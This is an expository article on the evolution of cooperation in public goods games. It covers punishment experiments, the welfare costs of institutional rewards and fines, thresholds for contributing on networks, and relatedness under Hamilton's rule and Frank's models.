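In **pool punishment**, players pay before the game for an enforcer, such as a sheriff or a police force, to fine free-riders. The enforcer can also fine players who don't pay for enforcement, and can identify them even when nobody free-rides. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, found that most participants chose it over punishing each other if it also punished contributors who didn't pay for enforcement. The drawback is that players pay for enforcement even when there is no one to punish. If each pays 0.3 into the pool every round, a population without free-riders earns 1.7 per player instead of 2.

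Pool punishment also rarely emerges in very large populations, even when players can opt out, as Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) note in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*. In their model, a fund that rewards contributors can lead a population from free-riding to pool punishment if it also rewards those who pay into the punishment pool, though the reward fund eventually disappears.

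Local interaction can help punishers survive because they may then live in separate clusters from contributors who don't punish, the second-order free-riders. Free-riders spread into the clusters of second-order free-riders, but punishers can resist them. Free-riders can thus eliminate the second-order free-riders before these outcompete the punishers.

Punishing may also benefit the punisher directly. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) simulated players who remember who has punished them and contribute whenever one of those punishers is in their group. A punisher gives up 1 to take only 0.9 from a free-rider, so it can't get ahead through the damage alone. In one run with groups of five, each contribution took 1 from the contributor and gave every member 0.8. Players evolved to punish about 20% of the free-riding they saw and to contribute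 about 90% of the time without being under threat. When the researchers removed the players' memory, punishment almost disappeared.

Those numbers also suggest that the group gained. Each act of free-riding reduced the group's total by 3, and the resulting punishments reduced it by another 1.52 on average, counting the losses of both punishers and punished. If punishing one act led to just one extra contribution later, the group gained more than it lost from the punishment.

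Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a model in which punishers share the burden, so each gives up less as more take part. A lone punisher ends up worse off, but punishing benefits the punishers if enough players do it together.

None of these answers guarantees that players will enforce behaviour that helps the group. Krasnow and colleagues recount that when Boyd and Richerson let punishers also punish contributors who failed to punish, punishment could stabilise any behaviour. Suppose each contribution costs the contributor 1 and adds only 0.5 to the group's total benefit. A fine of 1 on anyone who refuses would keep everyone contributing, and each player would lose 0.5. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that punishment helped to enforce contributions in experiments with groups of four, even though contributing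 was inefficient for the group.

### What happens when people can punish?

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the best-known experiment in 2002. Players in groups of four each had 20 money units per round. Nobody met the same partner twice, so punishment could benefit only the punished player's future partners. A player could give up one unit to take three from another group member. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary, shows contributions rising from round to round with this option and falling without it.

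Net earnings often moved in the opposite direction from contributions. National Geographic's *Winners don't punish* describes experiments by Anna Dreber and colleagues. Players cooperated in 52% and 60% of their moves in the two games with punishment, and in 21% and 43% in the two without it, but average earnings were no different with punishment than without. In one of the games with punishment, the five highest earners never punished anyone.

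Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected in 2008 that such games were too short. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports their experiment. The 207 participants played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds, and knew which. Each had 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed paid half a token to each group member. Punishers again gave up one token to take three away from the player they punished.

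An extra token from everyone therefore raised each player's earnings by half a token, which makes it possible to work out what punishment cost.

| Effect of allowing punishment, in tokens per player per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra contribution | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Earnings added by the extra contribution | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Implied cost of punishing and being punished | 6.5 | about 1.8 |
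| Net change in earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |

Punishment raised contributions more and cost less in the long game than in the ten-round game. Even in the first ten rounds, players in the long game contributed more and punished less severely. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* found a similar pattern. Groups with costly punishment earned less at first, but their earnings then rose, while groups that could only express disapproval showed no such rise.

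Punishment isn't guaranteed to raise welfare, even in a long game. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the 50-round experiment restricted the punishment strategies players could use. If players see each other's contributions only imperfectly, they may keep punishing throughout the game and earn less than they would if they couldn't punish.

Players can also punish contributors. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter compared participants in 16 cities. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, each player would have earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did. Without punishment, average contributions started between 8 and 14 tokens out of 20 and fell to about 5.

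When the researchers added punishment, people everywhere punished free-riders, but in some cities they also punished those who contributed more than they did. Reason's *Spare the Rod, Spoil Society* describes much of this as revenge. It was most common in places such as Muscat, Greece and Saudi Arabia, and least common in the United States, Australia and Britain. The researchers linked it to weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Groups that engaged in revenge earned significantly less. In the running case, if contributors lose an average of 0.3 to such punishment, free-riders have to lose more than 0.7 before a player earns more by contributing.

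The largest experiment suggests these disagreements partly reflect differences in design. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for up to 30 rounds. The researchers ran each version with and without punishment. They measured welfare on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone does, with no spending on punishment or reward.

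On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second round of experiments with 20 new versions, welfare fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. The effect varied widely between versions. In one of the new versions, punishment cut welfare from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised welfare from 0.63 to 0.81.

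Whether players could talk to each other was by far the best predictor of how well a group did with punishment. Longer games helped only when players could talk, which does not fit easily with the 50-round result. The amount a punisher could take away for each coin spent hardly improved the predictions, although it is central to most theoretical models. None of the 553 people who forecast the results, including 53 academics, did better than the researchers' statistical model.

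These experiments show how people learn and respond to each other, which is only indirect evidence about evolution. The participants brought their own norms and expectations, and those who earned less did not leave fewer successors. The results show how well punishment deters free-riding and how much the group loses through it. To find out whether a tendency to punish would spread, researchers would have to compare the success of punishers and non-punishers in the same population and know whom people copy. Dreber and colleagues found that frequent punishers earned the least, which is evidence against the tendency spreading through people copying high earners.

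Gächter and colleagues argued that their 50-round result supports models of group selection, which require punishment to raise a group's average payoff. Punishment did raise it in their experiment. But groups with higher payoffs would also have to grow, or attract imitators, faster than punishers declined within them, and the experiment didn't test this.

### Which incentives give the highest welfare?

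Han and colleagues calculate long-run welfare. For each possible mix of strategies, they add up the players' payoffs, subtract what any outside institution spends on incentives, and weight the result by the share of time the population has that mix.

In one model of institutional incentives, 50 players play a two-player dilemma in which each earns 1 if both contribute. When rewards delivered only 0.7 for each unit spent, welfare was highest at a reward of about 1.2, with roughly half the players contributing. When fines took away 3 for each unit spent, welfare was highest at a fine of about 1.6, with roughly 80% contributing. Stronger incentives brought contributions closer to 100% but lowered welfare.

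A similar calculation for the running example shows where the losses come from. The population has 100 players, β = 0.1, and mutations so rare that almost all the time either everyone contributes or everyone free-rides. An institution spends 1 for every 0.7 it adds to a contributor's payoff or takes from a free-rider's. It may destroy what it takes in fines or share it equally among all players.

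| Reward or fine per player | Share of time everyone contributes | Welfare per player with rewards | With fines that destroy payoff | With fines shared out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 44% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 85% | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.57 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 1.62 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.57 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 2.0 | almost 100% | 1.14 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

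Rewards do best at about 0.8. Larger rewards can hardly raise contributions further, but every contributor still receives one, and each unit delivered wastes 0.43. Fines are expensive when they are too small to work, because the whole population then spends long periods paying them, but almost nobody has to pay once they are large enough.

Very large fines look harmless here only because free-riders are so rare. If 5% of players free-ride whatever the penalty, the average payoff is 1.80 with a payoff-destroying fine of 0.8, but only 1.29 with a fine of 5. Mutations have a similar effect in Han and colleagues' model, so a moderate fine is best there.

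The number of contributors also affects how reward compares with punishment. At this efficiency, rewarding a contributor by one unit wastes 0.43 units, and fining a free-rider by one unit wastes 2.43 units if the fine is destroyed. Rewards therefore waste less in total until 85% of the population contributes, or 77% if the institution shares out the fines. Han and colleagues found that rewards gave positive welfare under a much wider range of conditions than fines, which needed an efficiency above 2.

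Part of the advantage of rewards in their model of players who reward or punish each other comes from assuming that a reward gives the recipient more than the giver spends. At the highest efficiency in their main comparison, a player spends 1 to give its partner 5, so two players who reward each other earn 5 apiece, compared with 1 for two punishers who both contribute. The exchange of rewards produces more than the original game does. If a reward only passed on what the giver spent, the rewarders would earn 1 too.

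### Does it matter who provides the money?

If the money for rewards comes from outside, the population can appear much better off than it is. In the last row of the table, each contributor earns 2 from the game and 2 as a reward, for a total of 4. Subtracting the 2.86 that the institution spends to provide that reward leaves 1.14. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assume an external budget but still subtract it from welfare. They find that the reward that maximises welfare can differ considerably from the cheapest one that achieves a given level of contribution.

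Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that, for fines and for rewards that deliver no more than the institution spends on them, the best incentive is either zero or, under strong selection, close to the size that just closes the payoff gap. They also find that the best fine is often zero, and that in a population of 100, rewards beat equally efficient fines if they deliver more than about 9% of what the institution spends.

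These results depend on how the paper measures welfare. It adds up welfare only while the population contains both contributors and free-riders, so it misses the main advantage of fines, which is that nobody pays them once everyone contributes. In the running case, a fine of 0.8 that destroys payoff lowers this total by more than 90% but raises average welfare over all time from 0.03 to 1.91. The measure also favours an incentive that exactly closes the gap, because the population then stays mixed for longer, so the total has more time to build up.

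Institutions also have to find out who contributed. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) models a government that taxes everyone's income to pay contributors a bonus. The government identifies each player's behaviour correctly with probability p, so some free-riders receive the bonus and some contributors don't. On average, contributors receive only 2p − 1 times the bonus more than free-riders do. In the running case, the bonus has to exceed 0.4/(2p − 1).

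The same formula applies to fines, but a mistaken fine harms a contributor. The table shows the resulting loss if everyone contributes and the fines destroy payoff.

| Accuracy (p) | Bonus or fine needed | Contributors fined by mistake | Loss per player from mistaken fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 2.00 | 40% | 0.80 |

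Mistaken bonuses waste less, because the money goes to another player. If the institution shares out its fines, mistakes no longer reduce the population's total payoff either, but they still shift it between players.

In Vaccario and colleagues' model, the government must use the same taxes to pay for greater accuracy and to repair the damage that free-riders cause. When most players contribute, greater accuracy also lowers the largest bonus the government can afford, because more contributors correctly qualify for it. Perfect cooperation is impossible in the model, but the government can reach high levels of cooperation if it adjusts its accuracy to the current level of contribution.

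*Cooperation versus social welfare* (Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of theory and experiments, argues that many other mechanisms have similar hidden costs. For example, reputation works only if someone collects and spreads information about past behaviour, and agreements made in advance usually need a third party to enforce them. The review also argues that people should design interventions mainly to raise welfare.

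## When do networks favour contributors, and does the population gain?

Most of the models so far put players into groups at random. Real individuals mostly interact with the same few neighbours, and they often copy those neighbours or leave offspring close by. Contributors then tend to live near other contributors and receive more of the public good than free-riders do.

Martin Nowak and Robert May drew attention to this effect in 1992 by simulating a two-player dilemma on a square grid. In each round, every player copied whichever neighbour had earned the most. Contributors survived by forming clusters, although they would have died out in a well-mixed population.

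We can apply the same copying rule to the running case (r = 3, c = 1) on a large grid where every player hosts a public goods game with its four nearest neighbours. Each player then takes part in five groups of five, and its payoff is its average over the five games.

| Starting pattern | Contributor at the boundary | Free-rider next to it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor among free-riders | −0.40 | 0.24 | The contributor disappears |
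| Square block of four contributors | 0.32 | 0.60 | The block disappears |
| Square block of nine contributors | 0.92 (middle of a side) | 0.84 | The block grows |
| Straight border between two large regions | 1.16 | 0.84 | Contributors advance |
| One free-rider among contributors | 1.76 | 2.40 | Free-riding spreads one step, then retreats |

At a straight border, a contributor has three contributing neighbours and the free-rider opposite has only one, which more than offsets the contributor's own contribution. In the last row, the lone free-rider's four neighbours copy it, but the five free-riders then reduce the contributions in each other's groups and earn at most 1.56. Each of the four has a contributing neighbour that earns 1.64, so it switches back to contributing.

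### A threshold for any network

The results of such simulations vary with the grid and copying rule, but Wang and Su derive a general condition for the linear game under weak selection. Each player hosts a group of itself and its neighbours, and also plays in the groups its neighbours host. Contributors put c into every group they belong to, and a player's payoff is again the average over its groups.

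The calculation starts from a population in which payoffs don't affect who copies whom. Any two players' strategies can be traced back through earlier copying to a common source. The further back this source is, the less likely the two players are to have the same strategy. The average time back to the common source for each pair comes from a set of linear equations that depend only on the network. These times are used to calculate how much more of the public good a contributor receives than the players it competes with, for each unit of r. Contributing is favoured once r is large enough for this advantage to outweigh the extra cost.

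The simplest case is a star, in which a central player, the hub, is linked to many outer players, the leaves, who are linked to nobody else. Under **death-birth updating**, a random player dies or gives up its strategy, and its neighbours compete to fill the place, with chances proportional to their fitness. The hub always fills a leaf's place, because the leaf has no other neighbour. Payoffs therefore matter only when the leaves compete to fill the hub's place.

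Each leaf plays in two groups, the hub's and its own. In the hub's group, all leaves receive the same share of the good, so a contributing leaf falls behind a free-riding one by its full contribution, c. In its own group, which has only two members, a contributing leaf pays c and gets back rc/2. The hub's contribution to that group is worth the same to either type of leaf. Over both groups, a contributing leaf is ahead by

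rc/2 − 2c,

which is positive if r is above 4, or two groups times two players. The number of leaves makes no difference.

Joining the hubs of several stars lowers the threshold further. The table compares large networks under death-birth updating and pairwise comparison, the rule in which a player compares itself with one random neighbour.

| Network | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|
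| Star | 4 | 4 |
| Star with its leaves linked in pairs | 5.25 | 3.38 |
| Two stars with linked hubs | 2.67 | 1.82 |
| Many stars with all hubs linked | 2 | 1.33 |
| Square lattice, groups of five | 5 | 3.57 |
| Square lattice, groups of nine | 9 | 5.79 |

Wang and Su conclude that stars can support contributing better than lattices. This comparison needs care because a leaf on a star can contribute without a net loss. A leaf gets back half of its multiplied contribution to its own group, so when r reaches 4, that return is 2c, which covers its contributions to both groups. The lattice with groups of nine has a higher threshold, but a contributor at that threshold gets back only 64% of what it contributes, so selection there favours contributors who bear a net loss.

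Linked stars can favour contributing even when it lowers the contributor's own payoff. With two stars and r = 1.82, a leaf gets back less than half of what it contributes. Leaves can copy only their hub, so most leaves around a contributing hub come to contribute, while those around a free-riding hub come to free-ride. The contributing hub then earns more than the free-riding hub, and its strategy can spread across the link. If players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them, a hub's success matters much more, and under death-birth updating the threshold for r falls to 1, the lowest value at which contributing helps the group at all.

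### Why the update rule matters

On a lattice under pairwise comparison, Wang and Su's condition reduces to r > n(N − 1)/(N − n), the same threshold as for a well-mixed population of the same size. The benefit of clustering cancels out because a contributor's neighbours share much of the good it produces and, under this rule, are also its competitors.

Under death-birth updating, a contributor competes with players two steps away, who are less likely to have gained from its contributions. *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations* (Li, Broom and colleagues, 2016) gives a threshold of n²/(n + 2) for large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. This is 3.57 for groups of five, which matches the table, and 7.36 for groups of nine. The second figure is too high for the lattice because the paper's method ignores triangles, in which two of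 a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Triangles make a contributor's benefits more likely to return to its own cluster.

*Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) compared five rules for how players change strategy on **hypergraphs**, which specify who belongs to each group instead of who is linked to whom. Under two of the rules, one of them a form of pairwise comparison, the threshold was higher than the average group size, so selection favours contributing only when contributors already get back more than they put in. The threshold was lowest by far when players picked a successful group and then copied any of its members, a rule that resembles competition between groups. The threshold also fell when groups had more members in common.

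Wang and Su calculated thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players and found that all of them can favour contributing except those in which every player is linked to every other, so that every group contains the whole population. But when they claim that public goods games support contributing on almost all networks, they count any threshold up to 30 as favourable. Groups in a population of eight have at most eight members, and in a group of eight a contributor profits from its own contribution once r is above 8.

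Real networks look less promising than the best artificial ones. For an alliance network of 16 tribes in New Guinea, the thresholds lie between about 13 and 17, depending on the model's details. The average group has about eight members, and a well-mixed population of 16 playing in groups of eight would have a threshold of 15, so the network makes little difference.

### How much does being favoured change?

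"Favoured" still means only that a single contributor's fixation probability exceeds 1/N, here under weak selection and averaged over all starting positions. On a lattice of 100 players with groups of five, death-birth updating favours contributors when r exceeds 3.77. With r = 4 and β = 0.01, a single contributor's chance of taking over is only about 1.03%, compared with 1% without selection.

If mutations are rare, this lattice population spends just over half its time with everyone contributing, compared with about 44% for a well-mixed population of the same size. The lattice reverses the direction of selection, but under weak selection it raises the long-run average payoff only from about 1.3 to 1.5, out of a possible 3.

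### When structure hinders contributors

Clustering can work against contributors if the good requires a minimum number of contributors. Li and colleagues studied the earlier game in which contributing costs 1 and each player receives b only if everyone in its group contributes. In a large well-mixed population, full contribution is stable if b exceeds 1, but on a network b must exceed (n − 1)/(n − 2), which is 1.33 for groups of five (n = 5). The table gives their results for groups of five.

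| b | Tipping point, well-mixed | Tipping point on the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 96% | Contributors always die out |
| 1.5 | 90% | 96% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 20 | 47% | 26% |
| 120 | 30% | Contributors always take over |

The network makes full contribution harder to reach if b is below about 2.2 and easier if b is above it. For example, when b = 1.2 and only one player on the network free-rides, all five of its groups fail and it earns 0. Each neighbour loses the good in two of its five groups and earns 3 × 1.2 − 5 = −1.4. Players two steps away lose it in one group and earn −0.2. Contributors further away earn 1, but they don't compete with the free-rider. In a well-mixed population, a rare free-rider would compete mainly with contributors whose groups had succeeded.

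Local structure therefore concentrates the damage on the players who could have stopped the free-rider from spreading. Everyone also ends up worse off, because the payoff falls from 0.2 per group to 0. Li and colleagues note an earlier example in the snowdrift game, a two-player dilemma in which a well-mixed population settles into a mix of both types.

Recent work on hypergraphs uses goods whose benefits rise or fall steadily with each contribution, as in the earlier model with the factor w. In *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026), every player belongs to the same number of groups and the population follows death-birth updating. The table gives the value r must exceed for selection to favour a single contributor in groups of three.

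| Effect of each further contribution | Each player in two groups | Each player in very many groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adds half as much as the last (w = 0.5) | 3.22 | 4.24 |
| Adds the same (w = 1) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Adds half as much again (w = 1.5) | 1.32 | 2.18 |

The last column approaches the well-mixed case, so structure helps contributors with all three kinds of good. The advantage shrinks if players conform, that is, if they are disproportionately likely to copy the majority in a group. A new contributor is nearly always in the minority, so conformity works against it whatever it earns.

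Results differ again under pairwise comparison. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) combined two-player games with diminishing returns and three-player games with increasing returns. When all players belonged to equally many groups, the results closely followed the well-mixed prediction. When a few players belonged to far more groups than the rest, contributors generally did better, but the outcome depended on where they started.

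In one set of simulations, 5% of the players contributed at first. Full contribution emerged at a much lower r when these were the best-connected players, but required a higher r than in a well-mixed population when they were the least connected. An uneven network can therefore help or hinder contributors depending on who contributes first, even with the same payoffs and initial number of contributors.

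### Who gains when everyone contributes?

In Wang and Su's model, everyone benefits when all players contribute. Each group member then receives rc for a contribution of c, so every player averages (r − 1)c regardless of how many neighbours they have. This result depends on players sharing equally in every group they contribute to. Many real benefits instead go to a contributor's neighbours, and some people have far more neighbours than others.

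McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, studied contributors who benefit only their neighbours, and called them producers. They distinguished several kinds of good by how the cost and benefit depend on the number of neighbours:

- **Proportional good:** a producer pays c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. An example is helping each of several colleagues separately.
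- **Divided good:** a producer pays c in total and splits b among its neighbours, as when a donor gives a fixed amount of blood to those who need it.
- **Open good:** a producer pays c in total and each neighbour receives the full b, as when somebody maintains a park.

If everyone has the same number of neighbours, these differ only in the scale of b and c. On uneven networks they can have opposite effects on welfare.

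A "rich club" is a network with a small central group whose members are linked to everyone, and outer players who are linked only to the central group. The table shows the payoffs if everyone produces in a rich club with six central and 94 outer players, where b = 0.5 and c = 1.

| Good | Payoff to each central player | Payoff to each outer player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 6.86 | −0.97 | −0.50 |
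| Open | 48.50 | 2.00 | 4.79 |
| Proportional | −49.50 | −3.00 | −5.79 |

With the divided good, each of the 100 players gives up 1 to produce 0.5, so the population loses 50 in total. An outer player splits its 0.5 among only six players, all of them central. A central player splits its 0.5 among 99 players, so the outer players get almost nothing back.

Selection can still favour producers of this good. McAvoy and colleagues count producers as favoured if a producer is more likely to take over the population than a non-producer, which determines whether the population spends more time dominated by producers or by non-producers. They proved that under pairwise comparison, with six central players, the ratio b/c needed to favour producers approaches zero as the outer group grows. Outer players can copy only central players, who look successful because they collect everyone else's contributions.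 Copying a central player's behaviour does not give an outer player the position that brings in those contributions.

The star, which is a rich club with one central player, shows how this can begin. Suppose b = 0.1 and c = 1 on a star of 500 players. The first producer is probably a leaf, and it loses 1. The hub may copy it by chance, and some leaves may then copy the hub. Once more than ten leaves produce, the hub earns more than anyone else, and selection helps production spread. When everyone else produces, a lone non-producing leaf faces a hub that earns about 49, so the hub is very unlikely to copy it.

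McAvoy and colleagues calculated that at the most favourable strength of selection, this population spends about 64% of its time with everyone producing. The average payoff is −0.9 when everyone produces, so the long-run average is about −0.58. Selection here keeps contributors common but leaves the population worse off than if nobody ever produced, in which case the average payoff would be 0.

Raising b to 2 makes production worthwhile in total, with an average payoff of 1 when everyone produces. But the hub receives about 997, and each of the other 499 players loses almost 1. This is the population's optimum by the measure of group welfare used so far, even though everyone except the hub would be better off if nobody produced.

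With a proportional good, neither outcome is possible. If everyone produces, a player with ten neighbours gives up 10c and receives 10b, for a payoff of 10(b − c). The payoff is proportional to b − c for any number of neighbours, so everyone gains if b exceeds c and everyone loses if b is below c. When everyone loses, the best-connected players lose the most, as in the last row of the rich-club table, so they have no success for others to copy. McAvoy and colleagues proved that under all three update rules they examined, selection can favour producers of a proportional good only if b is above c. In a rich club with six central players and a large outer group, b must be about 23 times c under pairwise comparison.

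The problem also arises in less extreme networks. McAvoy and colleagues studied a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers. With a divided good, selection favours producers once b is above about 2.57 times c. At that point production raises total payoff but leaves 75 scientists worse off than if nobody produced. For everyone to gain, b would have to be at least 34 times c.

This makes earlier results on uneven networks harder to interpret. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* reports simulations in which players share a public good with each neighbour in turn. Uneven networks helped contributors, and helped them far more when each contributor split one fixed payment among all its neighbours. Suppose that, under this fixed-payment rule, a hub has 100 neighbours linked only to it and the synergy factor is 1.5. When everyone contributes,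 the hub gains about 75, while each neighbour pays 1 and gets back 0.76.

Redistribution can undo the harm, but it weakens selection for producers. In one of McAvoy and colleagues' examples, producers on a star network of 100 individuals put part of the benefit they produce into a pool that everyone shares equally. With a benefit of b = 2 and a cost of c = 1, the leaves gain overall once about half the benefit goes into the pool. The benefit needed for selection to favour producers then doubles, because pooling reduces the hub's advantage over everyone else.

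### Do networks help people cooperate?

The models assume that players copy neighbours who earn more. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested whether networks have the predicted effect on people. The experiment placed 625 participants on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network with two to 16 neighbours. In every round, participants either cooperated with all their neighbours or defected against all of them. From each neighbour, a participant earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 if only the participant defected, and 0 otherwise.

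Cooperation started at around 60% and fell to about 30% on both networks. If neighbours' choices were independent, average earnings per interaction would have dropped from about 4.9 to 2.7, compared with 7 for mutual cooperation. When the researchers reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round, cooperation was similarly low.

Participants could see their neighbours' earnings, but these didn't predict what participants did next. They were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted that networks would make no difference if people behaved this way. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, likewise found much less cooperation among 400 players on lattices than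 the models predict.

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most such experiments had used the wrong payoffs. In a standard model with death-birth updating, a network favours cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours each player has. Several earlier experiments did not meet this condition, including one with a ratio of 3 and four neighbours per player.

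The researchers first had 109 students play 50 rounds on a ring, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the researchers shuffled them. They then recruited 1,163 people online and tested every combination of two, four or six neighbours with ratios of 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised only where the ratio was larger than the number of neighbours. In those games, cooperators also formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Everyone on a ring has the same number of neighbours, so the gains from cooperation aren't concentrated among a few players.

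The ratio is probably the main reason the experiments disagree, but it can't be the only one. Rand and colleagues calculated an equivalent ratio of 5.67 for Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' game. This is higher than the number of neighbours on both the lattice (four) and the uneven network (about three on average), so cooperation should have lasted under the rule. Rand and colleagues also object that the experiment ran each network only once, so a single unlucky session could have decided the result.

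Another likely reason is that the rule comes from a model in which players copy success, whereas Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' participants responded to their neighbours' behaviour. People who respond this way may still sustain cooperation on a small ring, because withdrawing cooperation from a defector harms at most one other person when each player has only two neighbours. That was the case in two of the three combinations that met Rand and colleagues' condition. Rand and colleagues doubt that reciprocity is enough, since cooperation declined among fixed neighbours whenever the ratio was too low. But a low ratio also gives people less to lose when a neighbour stops cooperating, so their experiments don't clearly separate the two explanations.

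People outside the laboratory can also leave neighbours who don't cooperate. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation on fixed networks fell from about 70% to 43% over 15 rounds, and it fell less when participants could change their links. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* that cooperation stayed high when people could change partners often, because they dropped defectors and formed links with cooperators. When they could change partners only rarely, cooperation declined as it had on fixed networks.

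## How alike must group members be for selection to favour the group optimum?

Contributors do better if their partners are more likely than average to contribute too. This happens on networks because players copy their neighbours. **Relatedness** (R) is the difference between the probability that a contributor's partner contributes and the probability that a free-rider's partner does, whatever the cause. It is 0 when groups form at random and 1 when all members of a group have the same strategy. In between, we can think of each partner as copying the player's strategy with probability R and otherwise being a random member of the population. If half the population contributes and R is 0.25, a contributor's partners contribute 62.5% of the time and a free-rider's partners 37.5% of the time.

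Shared ancestry is the best-known cause of this correlation, but *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011) stresses that the correlation does not imply any particular mechanism. People who seek out partners with similar habits are related in this sense even if they share no recent ancestor.

### Hamilton's rule in the linear game

Under Hamilton's rule (1964), selection favours helping if R times the benefit to others exceeds the cost to the helper. In the running case (n = 5, r = 3, c = 1), a contributor loses 0.4 and its four partners gain 2.4 in total, so selection favours contributing if R is above 0.4/2.4, or 1/6.

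The gain to partners had no effect on selection in random groups, because it reached contributors and free-riders equally. With relatedness, a contributor has on average 4R more contributing partners than a free-rider has, and receives 0.6 from each of them. This extra income of 2.4R has to outweigh the loss of 0.4. For any linear game in a large population, the condition is

r > n/[1 + (n − 1)R].

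The table applies it to groups of five.

| Group members | R | r above which contributors spread | Average payoff reached when r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| First cousins | 0.125 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Half-siblings | 0.25 | 2.50 | 2 |
| Full siblings | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Clones | 1 | 1.00 | 2 |

The payoff jumps from 0 to 2 because contributors have the same advantage or disadvantage whatever their share of the population, so they either take over or die out. Group members therefore don't have to be very alike for the population to reach its optimum in this game. Larger groups need more relatedness: if r stays at 3, the required R rises from 0.17 in groups of five to 0.30 in groups of 20, and approaches one third in very large groups.

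Reciprocity can also direct more benefits to contributors. It depends on responsiveness, the tendency to adjust to what others do. *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) argues that relatedness and responsiveness are distinct causes that strengthen each other, and that a single index of assortment can't replace both. In groups of more than two, for example, a player can benefit when its relatives prompt a third member to contribute.

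### When the group gets only part of the way

In the linear game, free-riding gains a player the same amount however many others contribute. In other situations, a little selfishness gains more when everyone else is restrained. *Demography and the tragedy of the commons* (Frank, 2011) gives a simple model of this. Each individual has a level of selfishness y between 0 and 1, and the average in its group is z. The group produces 1 − z, and the individual's share of that output is proportional to y/z, so its fitness is

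(y/z)(1 − z).

If everyone has the same level of selfishness, z, each has a fitness of 1 − z, so the group does best when z is close to 0. But in a group where the average level is 0.01, an individual at 0.02 takes twice the average share.

To find the ESS, suppose everyone has the same level z and a mutant is slightly more selfish. Each unit of extra selfishness has two effects on the mutant's fitness:

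- Its share of the output grows, which adds (1 − z)/z.
- Its group produces less. Other members tend to have the same mutation, so the group average rises by R for each unit. Each unit of increase in the average reduces fitness by y/z², which is 1/z when y = z, so the loss is R/z.

The two effects balance when 1 − z = R. The evolved level of selfishness is therefore 1 − R, and the group produces a fraction R of its maximum output.

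This result holds for large groups. In a small group of n members, an individual's own behaviour noticeably changes the average, so 1/n + R(n − 1)/n replaces R. In groups of five, this is 0.2 + 0.8R. Even unrelated members of small groups therefore show some restraint.

How closely related group members must be depends heavily on the game. The last column of the next table uses a different model, from *A general model of the public goods dilemma* (Frank, 2011). In this model, each individual divides its resources between itself and a public good, and its fitness is the amount it keeps multiplied by the group's average contribution. The group does best if everyone contributes half.

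| R in groups of five | Linear game, r = 3 | Competition for shares | Dividing resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.125 | 0% | 30% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Average fitness or payoff as a percentage of the group's best.*

Groups of half-siblings reach the optimum in one game, come fairly close in another and fall well short in the third. The optimum is hardest to reach when members compete for shares, because effort spent competing produces nothing, whereas resources that individuals keep for themselves still help them reproduce.

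The result also depends on how much the group needs the public good. Suppose that, in the model of divided resources, the group gets a benefit of 0.4 even if nobody contributes, and each contribution adds to that. Groups of half-siblings then evolve to contribute nothing, although they would do best if everyone contributed 30%.

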